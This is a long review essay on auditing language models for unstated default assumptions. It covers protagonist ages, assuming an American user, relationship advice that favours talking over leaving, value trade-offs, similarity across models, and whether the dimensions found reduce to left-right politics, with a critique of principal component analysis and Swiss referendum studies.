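A more direct approach is to leave an attribute unspecified, run the prompt many times and count the results. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, did this for age. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 500-word stories on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking, debt repayment and making friends. Each prompt asked for a story "for" an older adult, a younger adult or simply a person. Running each prompt three times on each model gave 594 stories. Claude Opus 5.5 then recorded each protagonist's age, with the source model and prompt hidden.

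| Prompt | Median age of the protagonist |
|---|---|
| A younger adult | 23 |
| A person | 30 |
| An older adult | 72 |

When the prompt did not specify an age, half of the protagonists were between 27 and 34, and only 6% were between 40 and 59. The median age ranged from 26 in stories about employment to 38 in stories about new technology. Of the 198 protagonists, 15 were 60 or over, and Gemini wrote all of them.

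An auditor would probably have predicted young protagonists. The near-absence of middle-aged ones is more surprising. The topics don't explain it, because people of fifty also have careers, debts and savings.

Only 24% of these stories state an age. Claude estimated the rest from clues such as career stage and family relationships, so its own defaults may have influenced the results. For example, if Claude assumes that anyone with a roommate and a gym membership is about thirty, it would estimate that age for Emma regardless of the age GPT-5 would have given her. The best evidence against this is that the median was also 30 in the stories that state an age. The prompt's wording is a second weakness, because a story "for" an older adult could mean one for an older reader. This affects the comparison groups more than the stories about "a person".

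In *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, wrote 51,840 texts about people in six roles and 12 places. The program that extracted the characters' attributes was allowed to use only explicit statements, not guesses from names or cultural cues. For example, it records a character named Emma as a woman because of the pronoun used for her, but records no race, religion or sexual orientation if the text doesn't state them.

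The stricter rule avoids the judge's guesses but leaves little to count. When the prompts did not mention demographic attributes, gender was the only one the researchers could score for all six models. Their main results therefore come from prompts that told the model to give the character a gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without saying which. Zheng and colleagues warn against reading these results as the models' unprompted defaults. A model might make every character Christian when told to choose a religion, but leave religion out of most stories otherwise.

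The gender that models assume seems to depend on the character's role. Zheng and colleagues asked each model 30 times for a chief executive in the United States, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Finkley and colleagues, whose work Sojib and colleagues summarise, found that when the prompt did not specify an animal character's gender but the story expressed one, it was disproportionately male. These findings are hard to reconcile with a single "default person". For chief executives, the default may reflect developers' efforts to correct an older bias.

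### Asking questions whose answers depend on place

Some questions have a factual answer that differs between countries, so a model's answer directly shows which country it assumed. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 such questions, including "What is the legal drinking age?" and "Who was the first president?" Annotators translated them into 12 languages and supplied the correct answers for 49 places. The researchers asked 32 models these questions, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The language of the question was the only clue to the place.

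An American answer is not always a mistake. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may be right. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the overlap:

B = (share of replies that contain the US answer) − (share of local answers that equal the US answer)

Across the 11 languages other than English, the first share was 50% and the second was 26%, so B averaged 0.24. B ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

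The score counts any reply that contains the American answer, even if the reply also gives other answers. A judge model sorted the replies that the overlap does not explain into four kinds.

| What the reply does | Share of all replies |
|---|---|
| Gives the local answer and adds the American one | 17.5% |
| Picks the option that matches the US when several places share the language | 8.7% |
| Replaces the local answer with the American one | 6.5% |
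| Uses the US only as a point of comparison | 1.4% |

In the largest group, a model asked in Korean for the international phone code replied that it depends on the location and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. That reply gives the US a special place, but the user can see that there is a choice. The replies in the second and third rows, about 15% of the total, are closer to unmarked defaults, meaning defaults that the output does not flag. A model that answers a French question about the signing of "the constitution" with the date 1787 has assumed the wrong country.

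Training models to follow instructions raised B in every model family that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared. It also made them list more answers, and the two increases correlated at 0.95. Much of the rise in B may therefore come from longer lists that usually include the United States, rather than from a stronger assumption that the user is American.

### When the model knows the local answer

A wrong answer might show ignorance instead of a default. To separate the two, researchers can name the place and ask again. Asked in Japanese about the colour of a pumpkin, GPT-4o answered "orange", but when the question mentioned Japan it correctly answered "green". Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call this the explicit–implicit localization gap and define it as

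gap = P(local answer | "I live in X" + question in English) − P(local answer | question in the local language)

The gap was measured with two-option questions about names, cities and customs for seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. It was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 points for the small multilingual model Aya in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 22 points for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 35 for the 9-billion-parameter version. Putting one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed most of the gap.

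The definition compares an English prompt that names the country with a prompt in another language that does not, so the two differ in language as well as in whether the country is named. A model that reads Bengali badly would show a large gap even if it had no tendency to assume an American user. The effect of the single dish name is better evidence of a default, because one word is unlikely to improve the model's Bengali.

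When the prompt did not state a culture, GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. A refusal doesn't help someone who wants a typical name for a character, but it avoids a hidden assumption.

Naming the culture can make stories more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts, with and without a stated country. Stating the country made the stories more alike in all five models, and a judge model rated them more stereotyped. The repeated clay pot in the metaphor study looks like the same effect. A user in India who names the country to avoid getting a story that ignores it may therefore get a story full of clichés.

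Users could also reveal who they are indirectly, over many conversations. For *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,936 requests whose right answer depends on something the request leaves out, such as the user's age, country or faith. A request for nacho toppings is one example, since some users won't eat pork. The chat history contains clues to the missing fact, but in conversations about other subjects. Even GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave a reply that suited the user only about half the time. Retrieval systems, which select old conversations by their similarity to the request, rarely found the relevant ones, so the result does not show that the models preferred a default to the evidence. Either way, the user gets a generic answer that doesn't account for the missing fact.

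### What would count as a neutral default

Calling any of these defaults biased requires a standard for what an unbiased model would produce. For American chief executives, that standard could be the real share of women in the job (about 33%), women's share of the population (49.8%), or an equal split between two categories (50%). When a model makes 77% of these executives women, the share is too high by all three standards. A share of 40% would be too high by the first and too low by the other two.

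Zheng and colleagues argue that the right standard cannot be chosen from data alone. They divide the choice into four decisions: what the outputs are for, whose representation counts, how much weight each person or category gets, and which statistics to use. For fiction set in a named country, they count every resident equally, so each group should appear in proportion to its share of the population. They reject the current workforce as a standard because the goal would then be to match today's labour market, which partly reflects past discrimination. Someone simulating a real workforce could reasonably choose that standard.

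Giving every category the same share is not neutral, because the result depends on how one draws the categories. With "Christian", "Muslim" and "no religion", Christians would get a third of the characters. If one splits Christians into Catholics and Protestants, they would get half. When the researchers scored the same texts against equal shares instead of population shares, the scores for individual combinations of place, role and attribute moved by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the choice of standard can matter as much as the choice of model.

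Mor-Lan and colleagues make a choice of this kind in their study of places. Within a language, they compare the models with a standard that gives each country roughly equal weight. By that standard, Honduras and Bolivia appear too rarely, and Mexico and Spain too often. But if every speaker counted equally, Mexico ought to appear far more often than Honduras. In their data, a country with ten times the population scored only 0.19 higher, where 1 means that a country appears as often as expected, so small countries may well be over-represented per person.

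The problem is worse for age. The rule of equal residents needs a country, and the prompt "a story about online banking for a person" does not name one. Anyone who picks a population to compare the protagonists with therefore fills in part of what the prompt left open.

A balanced distribution is also the wrong goal for many practical questions, because a single answer can be wrong, such as an emergency number for the wrong country. In fiction, as Zheng and colleagues point out, no single character is an error. A model that chose the user's country at random, in proportion to population, would have no bias towards the United States but would be wrong for most people. It would do better to ask which country the user is in, or to say which one it has assumed.

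### Who chooses the attribute

These studies all examined attributes that the researchers had chosen in advance. Cheng and colleagues chose race and gender, Tan and Lee chose the lists of labels, Sojib and colleagues chose age, and Mor-Lan and colleagues chose country. These dimensions are all familiar, so most of the findings are new only as previously unreported facts about them. Some newer tools look for associations that nobody listed, but they start from a named group.

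In the most open-ended part of this work, Sojib and colleagues read a large sample of the stories about younger and older adults and drew most of their themes from the text instead of setting them in advance. The stories tended to present an older character's success as remarkable for her age, and younger relatives sometimes took over. In one story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad." The assumption about the 81-year-old father appears again here, and counting ages would not have revealed it. These findings call for some caution, because older protagonists solved the central problem in 46% of their stories and younger ones in 57%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

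But the researchers left the 198 stories about "a person" out of this reading, and those are where unmarked defaults would appear. A language model could do a first pass by listing every detail in each story that the prompt did not specify. A program would then count which details hardly vary over a hundred runs of the same prompt. For stories like Emma's, the list might include the roommate, the city, the health insurance and the new job after six weeks. The new job is not on any demographic checklist, and it implies a judgement about how unemployment normally ends. The list would be less likely to mention that Emma never prays or that nobody depends on her income, because the model would have to detect what is missing from the story.

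## Assumptions about how people should live, and those all models share

Emma's quick return to work reflects an assumption about what normally happens. When a user asks for advice instead of a story, the model's answer also has to rest on assumptions about what people should do. These may be that talking resolves conflicts, that personal growth matters more than duty, or that therapists and the police deserve trust.

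### Talking it over or leaving

For *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) took 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where strangers answer questions and vote on the answers. In January 2026 he gave the posts to four inexpensive models, without any instructions, and compared each reply with the highest-voted substantial comment.

One poster's husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1 nano suggested couples counselling and an open conversation about boundaries. That reply assumes that the marriage should continue and that talking, perhaps with a professional, can repair it.

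The main measure is the leave ratio,

leave ratio = leave words / (leave words + stay words)

where leave words include "divorce" and "walk away", and stay words include "communicate" and "couples therapy". Van Nuenen also calculated it for 153 posts on which at least 70% of the comments leaned towards leaving.

| Source of the advice | All posts | The 153 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top-voted comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
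| DeepSeek V3 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as the commenters did, so they seem to have identified many of the same problems. Because the gap between the models and the commenters is widest where the community is most certain, Van Nuenen concludes that the models avoid telling people to act, however clear the situation is.

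The table supports only part of this conclusion. The models' average rises from 0.30 to 0.46, so their advice does respond to the situation, although it is about half the community's figure in both columns. Choosing posts because their comments favoured leaving guarantees a high human figure, and would tend to widen the gap whatever the models did. A better test uses the 891 posts that all four models had classified as involving harm, since that choice did not depend on the comments. For those posts, the ratio was 0.64 for the community and 0.39 for the models.

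Counting words is a crude method, since "stay with a friend tonight" could count as advice to save the relationship. But when two people compared 50 pairs of answers, they judged the human answer more favourable to leaving in 76% of cases, so the direction of the difference is probably right.

Van Nuenen also asked the models to answer 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would. This narrowed the gap in recommendations to leave by 38%, and DeepSeek told one poster "DUMP HER". The models' preference for talking is at least partly a default, because they can recommend leaving on request. The same instruction widened another gap by 77%, as the models became even more likely to validate the poster's feelings than to give explicit permission, such as "you can leave".

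### Advice that presupposes an answer

In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 prompts that don't make clear what has happened. The prompts cover romance, teachers, workplaces and friendships. In one, a supervisor has been unusually cold in two meetings, but nothing explicit has happened. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered every prompt in March 2025.

Of the 72 responses, 63 gave advice based on an interpretation that the evidence did not support, and the other nine preserved the uncertainty. One prompt asked whether a friend who hadn't repaid a debt had forgotten it or was avoiding the subject. Gemini leaned towards one explanation and recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation" to remove the ambiguity. This advice treats the debt as an awkward oversight and assumes that clearing the matter up is better than leaving it alone, though some people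 would rather lose a small sum than raise it with a friend.

Gemini gave such advice in all 24 responses, GPT-4o in 23 and Claude in 16. All 18 responses about workplaces contained it.

These figures are less reliable than they look. The first author coded all the responses, and Yuan and colleagues report no measure of agreement with a second coder. They also told the models, in the system prompt, that they were helping someone interpret an ambiguous situation, which encourages interpretation. The counts also conflict. Yuan and colleagues report the same total, 63 responses, for hedged wording around a single favoured reading, and say the remaining nine had neither problem. The same 63 responses would then have both problems, so each model should have the same count for both, but Claude has 16 for one and 22 for the other. No people answered the prompts, so the study can't show whether a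 friend would have been more careful.

### Growth and connection

Suppose the 81-year-old father has started having falls and his daughter has a job offer abroad. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 5,728 dilemmas like this from four Reddit forums. GPT-4o named the main value behind each of the two options in a dilemma, which produced 2,288 distinct values. The researchers used the clustering procedure from *Values in the Wild* to reduce these to four groups: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. Taking the job would probably count as growth, and staying near the father as connection.

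Three models then chose one option in each dilemma, without giving reasons. For any two groups *i* and *j*, let R_ij be the share of dilemmas between them in which the model chose the option based on *i*. The overall score of *i* is its average against the other three groups:

R_i = (R_ij + R_ik + R_il) / 3

If connection won 40% of its contests with growth, 45% with security and 44% with achievement, for example, its score would be 0.43.

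Connection had the lowest score in all three models. It scored below growth by 0.125 in GPT-4o, 0.159 in DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.199 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the friendship forum, the gap was about 0.33 in every model. Growth and achievement shared first place, with no significant difference between them, and care came last, so the study's title is slightly misleading.

The weakness is that Chen and colleagues compare the scores with 0.5, the score of a value that wins as often as it loses, and not with people's choices. The options in real dilemmas are not equally good. If many people on a friendship forum ask whether to drop a friend who treats them badly, the option labelled "connection" will often be the worse one, and a sensible person might reject it just as often as the models did.

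The result also seems to conflict with van Nuenen's, where the models preferred talking over leaving. This may be partly because a forced choice, like the two-option tests that Mahajan and colleagues criticise, doesn't let a model suggest a conversation first.

None of these studies measured trust in institutions. The closest measure is van Nuenen's count of therapeutic words. These appeared 4.7 to 11.0 times per thousand tokens in the models' advice and 2.4 times in the community's. But the word list includes "boundaries" and "healing", so a model could score highly without recommending a therapist.

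### Why comparing models hides what they share

The models in each study differed in degree but mostly leaned the same way. A search that only compared them with one another would have reported the differences and missed the common tendency. To see why, let m_A be the share of model A's answers that make a certain assumption. It can be split into a part *s* that all the models share and a part d_A that is specific to A:

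m_A = s + d_A

Subtracting the figure for model B gives

m_A − m_B = (s + d_A) − (s + d_B) = d_A − d_B

The shared part cancels, whether *s* is 5% or 95%. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions about ageing parents, with these invented results.

| Assumption in the answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The children should provide the care | 70 | 65 | 10 | 60 |
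| The father need not be consulted | 96 | 95 | 97 | 2 |

A comparison between the models would report the first assumption and miss the second, although the second affects nearly every answer. Adding a fourth model would help only if that model consulted the father more often. The proposer pipelines, the comparisons of learned features and the stress test's disagreement filter all remove what the models share, in some form.

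*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) tested four models on 690 simulated accounts of minor conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict 65% of the time, while GPT-4.1 mini and two Llama models more often offered insights without one. Comparing the models would easily reveal that difference. But no model ever refused on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't judge who was wrong. All four acted as if the request was suitable for a chatbot, and comparing them would not have revealed this.

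Extracting values from one model's conversations avoids the subtraction, though the labelling model may share the assumption and miss it.

### How similar the models' answers are

Comparing models with each other misses more when the models have more in common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how similar models' answers are. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real users, with each model answering each request 50 times. The average cosine similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Some answers shared whole phrases, and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a page about success and wealth.

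Interpreting these averages requires knowing how similar two answers to the same request would be if they expressed different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) estimates a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for such pairs, which is roughly the lower end of the original range. Between 20% and 32% of them also passed 0.8, the main threshold for calling answers alike. But the original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. The paper leaves open whether the hivemind is real, partly because nobody collected human answers to the same requests.

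Even high similarity would not establish a shared value assumption, because embeddings largely reflect topic. Labelling the idea in each answer, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for metaphors about time, is more informative. Of 750 metaphors from 15 recent models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so this figure probably overstates how similar the models' metaphors are in general. People might also compare time to a river. But an auditor could use the same method on advice, labelling whether each answer suggests consulting the father and counting across models.

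### Comparing models with something else

To find a shared assumption, an auditor needs a baseline that doesn't share it. If *h* is the share of a human group's answers that make the assumption, the comparison becomes

m_A − h = s + d_A − h

and *s* no longer cancels. If geriatric nurses planned without the father in 40 of 100 answers, the second row of the invented table would show gaps of 55 to 57 points. The result now depends on the nurses as much as on the models, though, and an assumption that both make will still disappear. Van Nuenen's models and commenters both describe bad relationships in terms such as "gaslighting", for example, so comparing them cannot show that this psychological vocabulary is itself a choice.

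Survey populations offer a much broader baseline than one forum. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026) compares its 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, economics and society. The models answered 242 of the survey's items, and the researchers converted both sets of answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. Most models differed more from the closest country than the two most different countries differed from each other. Nine of the 12 closed models listed individually were closest to a group that made up 10.5% of respondents and scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

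The researchers conclude that advanced models have settled into a narrow core of values at the edge of the human range. The models' answers are far from typical human ones, but the study's design may exaggerate the gap, because the models answered every item in 625 imagined situations with varying economic or social pressure, while people answered an ordinary survey. The range also looks narrow partly because the study compares repeated answers from one model with single answers from a whole population, and one person interviewed a thousand times would probably also vary less than a country does.

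The core is not very uniform either. People are on average 0.53 from the human average, while the closed models range from 0.54 for Doubao 1.5 to 1.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.61.

The survey is a targeted probe, so it would not show whether models consult old people before making plans for them.

Comparing a model with older models or with its own base model requires no human answers. The same study finds that successive generations of GPT, Qwen and Llama gave increasingly concentrated answers. Instruction tuning also narrowed the spread of answers and moved their average, towards the human average in Qwen but largely in another direction in early Llama models. Comparison with a base model can show what later training added, but not what the model learned from pretraining text, because the base model learned that too. If people writing online about care homes seldom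 mention asking the parent, both versions may also fail to mention it.

Another possibility is to keep the same model and change the society described in the prompt. The 625 situations in the survey study do this in a limited way by varying economic conditions, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. Prompts about norms significantly changed the scores on eight of Schwartz's ten values, and prompts about hierarchy changed six.

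An auditor could extend this to open-ended advice. In a test prompt, a user could say they were burgled in a country where the police demand bribes and village elders settle most disputes. If the model still recommends going straight to the police, it is probably applying a general assumption that the police deserve trust. If it recommends the elders, its usual advice depends on facts about institutions that most prompts leave out. The auditor could likewise set the father's case in a country without care homes.

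| What the auditor compares a model with | What this can reveal | What stays hidden | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other current models | Differences between models | Whatever they all assume | Tried widely |
| An online community | Departures from its norms | Assumptions it shares with the models | Tried on relationship advice |
| A survey population | Unusual positions on the survey's questions | Anything the survey doesn't ask | Tried on 106 models |
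| Older or base models | Effects of later training | Assumptions from earlier training | Tried on survey questions |
| The same model, in another society | Advice that depends on local institutions | Assumptions that no described society changes | Tried on survey questions, proposed for advice |
| People answering the same open-ended prompts | Ideas that models rarely produce | Assumptions those people share with the models | Proposed by Schaeffer and colleagues |

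For the last of these, the choice of people matters a great deal. Adult children might leave the father out as often as the models do, but a group of 81-year-olds would probably do so less often.

### When a departure is sound judgement

A model that differs from a human group may be giving better advice. The commenters on r/relationship_advice hear one side of a story, can't find out what the poster left out, and don't know whether the poster has the money to leave. Voting also rewards confident answers. Van Nuenen points out that the community agrees most readily on familiar kinds of story, such as controlling behaviour, which accounts for 28% of the posts with strong consensus but only 8% of all posts. Given these limits, a model's caution could be a strength. Similarly, few people would want a model to match a survey population that was hostile to a minority.

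Detecting an assumption doesn't show that it is wrong. The statement "These models recommend talking where this community recommends leaving" is true whichever advice is better. Van Nuenen accordingly treats the forum as a baseline for measuring divergence and says he doesn't want models to imitate it. Knowing about the assumption is still useful, because a developer can decide whether to keep it and a user can ask for the other kind of advice.

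In practice, it is hard to describe the models' advice without also judging it. Van Nuenen concludes that the models' style puts corporate caution ahead of the directness that people often need to escape harm, but the leave ratios cannot support this judgement. Supporting it would require evidence about what happened to people who followed each kind of advice, which none of the three advice studies collected.

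## Whether discovered dimensions reduce to left and right

A preference for talking through marital problems rather than leaving could count as conservative, because it keeps marriages together, or as progressive, because it relies on counselling and open discussion. A sceptic might argue that open-ended discovery mostly finds indirect expressions of political leaning like this one. If so, an auditor could skip the search and give the model a political questionnaire.

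This reduction claim has a weak form and a strong form:

- Weak: scores on a discovered dimension correlate with scores on left–right.
- Strong: once an auditor knows the left–right scores, nothing reliable remains in the scores on the discovered dimension.

The weak claim can be true when the strong one is false, and only the strong one would make the search redundant. Suppose a judge model scores answers on whether they give the 81-year-old father a say, and these scores have a reliability of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.5 with left–right scores. Left–right then leaves two thirds of the reliable variance unexplained if the left–right scores are perfectly reliable, or 58% if their reliability is 0.8.

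Both claims also need a definition of left–right, because economic and social positions can fall on opposite sides of it. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of France's National Front, a party usually called far right that supports left-leaning economic policies.

### How principal component analysis works

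Much of the evidence comes from principal component analysis, a way of summarising many correlated scores with a few new ones. Suppose an auditor scores fifty models on how often their answers imply that children should care for their parents and how often their answers mention family duty. Each model is a point on a chart with one axis for each score. If the scores tend to rise together, the points form a long, thin cloud, and a model's position along its length is a good summary of both scores.

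With *p* scores for each respondent, the analyst subtracts the average from each score and finds the weights that give the sum

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_p x_p

the largest possible variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always produce more variance. This sum is the first principal component. The second component is the sum with the most variance among those whose weights are at right angles to the first set, and so on. A component's share is its variance divided by the total variance of the original scores.

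If the two scores about family care each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.8, the first component is their sum divided by √2. Its variance is 1.8 out of a total of 2, or 90%. The second component is the difference between the scores divided by √2, and it accounts for the other 10%. It separates models whose answers assume children will provide care but rarely mention duty from models whose answers often mention duty but recommend paid carers.

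The calculation produces only weights. Researchers name each component by looking at which scores have the largest weights, so "left–right" is always an interpretation. The method also forces components to have zero correlation with one another in the sample. Even if the first component really is left–right, its zero correlation with the second is therefore not a discovery about the models.

### Nineteen models on 3,991 political figures

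Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, used this method without asking any model for a political opinion. The study later appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*, as Dolan reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026). It had six steps:

1. Buyl and colleagues selected 3,991 people from a database of historical figures. All of them had Wikipedia summaries in the six official languages of the United Nations, and none was born before 1850 or died before 1920. Just over half were politicians or soldiers.
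2. They asked 19 models to describe each person with a prompt such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", in each of the six languages that the model supports.
3. In a new conversation, they gave the description back to the same model as something that "someone" had written, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. The five permitted answers ran from "very negative" (0) to "very positive" (1).
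4. They removed unusable responses. About 14% of the descriptions did not match the person's Wikipedia summary or were refusals.
5. GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and assigned tags from a list of 61, such as "equality" or a negative view of the European Union. For each combination of model and language, the researchers averaged the ratings of everyone with a given tag.
6. They centred these averages and ran a principal component analysis on them.

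Each combination of model and language counts as one respondent, for a total of 77. Claude's description of Snowden, for example, mentioned that some call him a hero and others a traitor, and Claude rated it neutral. Starting a new conversation greatly reduced refusals, apparently because the model was now judging someone else's text.

This design is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, but the score combines how a model writes with how it judges writing. A model that writes warmly about a dictator and rates warm writing as normal would appear neutral. Using a single judge model for all the descriptions would have avoided this but added that judge's own assumptions.

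The first component explained 54.7% of the variance. Buyl and colleagues interpret it as a range from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Respondents prompted in English, French and Spanish were on the progressive side, and those prompted in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were on the conservative side. Google's Gemini was far to the progressive side, while Jais and Silma, two models built for Arabic, were at the conservative extreme. The second component explained 11.3% and ran from a China-critical position to a multipolar, free-market world order.

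Comparisons between groups mostly confirmed what people already suspected, as the researchers say. American models prompted in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among the American models, Gemini and xAI's Grok were far apart, as many auditors would have guessed. Less predictably, Claude and GPT-4o were closer to Grok than to Gemini. The data date from November and December 2024, and the developers have since replaced these models.

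### An open choice of people and a fixed list of tags

Buyl and colleagues say their broad selection of people kept the study open-ended, because they did not have to specify any ideological dimension in advance. This is true of the data collection, but the tags limit what the analysis can find. The tags come from the Manifesto Project, which codes the topics in political parties' manifestos, and every component is a weighted sum of the 61 tag averages. If some models wrote more warmly than others about scientists who neglected their families, the difference would mostly average out, because there is no tag for it.

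Edits to the tagging scheme probably also influenced the second component. The original scheme covers opinions of the European Union but has no separate tags for opinions of China and Russia, so the researchers added some. Without the China tags, the component might have had a different meaning or a smaller share.

The analysis could have used individual people's ratings instead. These ratings are public, so another team could still do this. A component that separated, say, founders of charities from founders of companies could then appear, whether or not a party manifesto would mention the distinction.

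### Why a large first component does not settle the matter

A component's share depends on how many items measure the same thing, so 54.7% does not measure how much of the models' values is left–right. In a set of ten standardised items, each with a variance of 1, some might measure political leaning and the rest something unrelated, such as whether a model gives old people a say. The shares of the two components are as follows.

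| Items on politics and on old people | Items that measure their trait perfectly | Items on the same trait that correlate at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 80% and 20% | 52% and 16% |
| 5 and 5 | 50% and 50% | 34% and 34% |
| 2 and 8 | 20% and 80% | 16% and 52% |

In the last column, the rest of the variance is specific to single items. The models are the same in every row, and only the auditor's choice of items differs. With five items of each kind, the method can't separate the two traits, because any mixture of them has as much variance as either one alone.

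Many of the 61 tags have similar meanings. Buyl and colleagues found that models from Western countries gave relatively positive ratings to people with tags for minority groups, equality, demographic groups, multiculturalism, civic-mindedness, culture, peace, and freedom and human rights. These eight tags may represent only two or three separate ideas. The averages also overlap because one person can have several tags. Snowden has eight, so a high rating for him raises eight averages. Similar tags and overlapping averages would both tend to enlarge the first component.

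The choice of respondents matters in the same way. Suppose that models differ on left–right with a standard deviation of 2 and on an unrelated trait with a standard deviation of 1, and that each trait has the same number of unstandardised items. The variances are 4 and 1, so left–right accounts for 80% of the total and the other trait for 20%. If the auditor drops the models furthest to the left and right, and the left–right standard deviation falls to 1, each trait accounts for half. Buyl and colleagues chose their models partly for political and geographic diversity, which was sensible for their purpose but made a large political component more likely.

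The first component is also probably not the ordinary left–right axis. Models from Western countries were relatively critical of people tagged with nationalisation and Marxism, whereas a left-wing economic position would normally mean judging them more favourably. The component seems closer to the social half of left–right, mixed with differences between languages and regions.

The rest of the variance does not look like noise either. After the first component, 45.3% of the variance remains, and the analysis allows at most 59 further components, for an average of about 0.8% each. If the remainder were pure noise, with 77 respondents and 61 tags, its largest component would normally hold about three and a half times that average, or 2.7%. The second component holds 11.3%. This comparison is rough because tags that share people also share noise. A better check would be whether two random halves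 of the people give each respondent a similar position on the second component.

The study therefore gives some support to the weak claim within politics, because many political judgements varied together. It counts against the strong claim even there, because a sizeable second component remains. It cannot test either claim for values outside politics, because all the tags are political.

### Swiss questions and Swiss referendums

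If the left–right dimension explained most of a model's judgements, its position on one political test should predict its position on another. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this with two Swiss sources. For the first, 66 models answered the German version of Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps voters find candidates who share their views. For the second, nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were given official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on nearly all of them in the main test, which left eight models.

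Barmettler ran the principal component analysis on the questionnaire answers of 184 members of the Swiss parliament, then placed the models in the resulting space. The first two components explained 66.8% of the variance among the politicians, and the first closely followed the usual order of the parties from left to right. All the models fell in a narrow area left of the centre of parliament. In four of the six parties, members varied more on the first component than the models did.

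This narrow range counts against the reduction claim, because if models barely differ on left–right, it can't account for much of how they differ on anything else. The models' country of origin did not predict their position, which seems to conflict with Buyl and colleagues' findings. But Barmettler used one language and questions about Swiss policy, while much of the contrast in the earlier study came from other languages and from figures such as Hong Kong's opposition leaders.

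A space built from politicians also misses differences on questions where the politicians all agree. If every member of parliament agreed that old people should have a say in where they live, a question about it would have no variance among them and would get a weight of zero. A model that disagreed with all of them on that question would have the same position in the space as if it had agreed. So the analysis can place models on the politicians' axes without showing whether describing the models takes additional axes.

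For each of the eight models, Barmettler then calculated the rank correlation between the parties' left-to-right order and the model's agreement with each party.

| | Smartvote questionnaire | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between party position and agreement | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Models with a significant correlation | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Parties that most models agreed with most | Left | Centre |

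A negative number means more agreement with the left. A model's left–right position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its referendum votes (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55), though with eight models the test could have detected only a very strong relationship. If two measures of left–right position disagree this much, anyone who claims that a new dimension "is really left–right" needs to specify which measure they mean.

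The move to the centre may reflect memorised referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss electorate on 97.9% of the referendums, and it may have memorised some of the results from its training data. Barmettler argues that memorisation would not explain the change in party agreement, but it could if voters usually sided with the centre parties, because a model that reproduced the results would then look centrist. Agreement with voters was not significantly lower for referendums held after a model's release, but the two models with usable data had only eight such referendums each.

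Two models did not fit the left-right axis. Grok 4.20 voted no on 91% of the proposals where a yes was progressive and on 94% of those where it was conservative. Mistral Large voted no on 78% and 88%, respectively. Barmettler calls this aversion to change, which would be a value assumption unrelated to the direction of the change.

A settled dislike of change does not explain Mistral's answers well, because it should not depend on the language. Mistral's share of yes votes was 17% in German, 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, in which it also refused many questions. Grok's share stayed between 6% and 17% in all four languages, which fits a dislike of change better, but Grok may just tend to answer "no". Rewording the proposals so that a yes vote preserved the current law would distinguish these two explanations.

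### Two corners of the political plane

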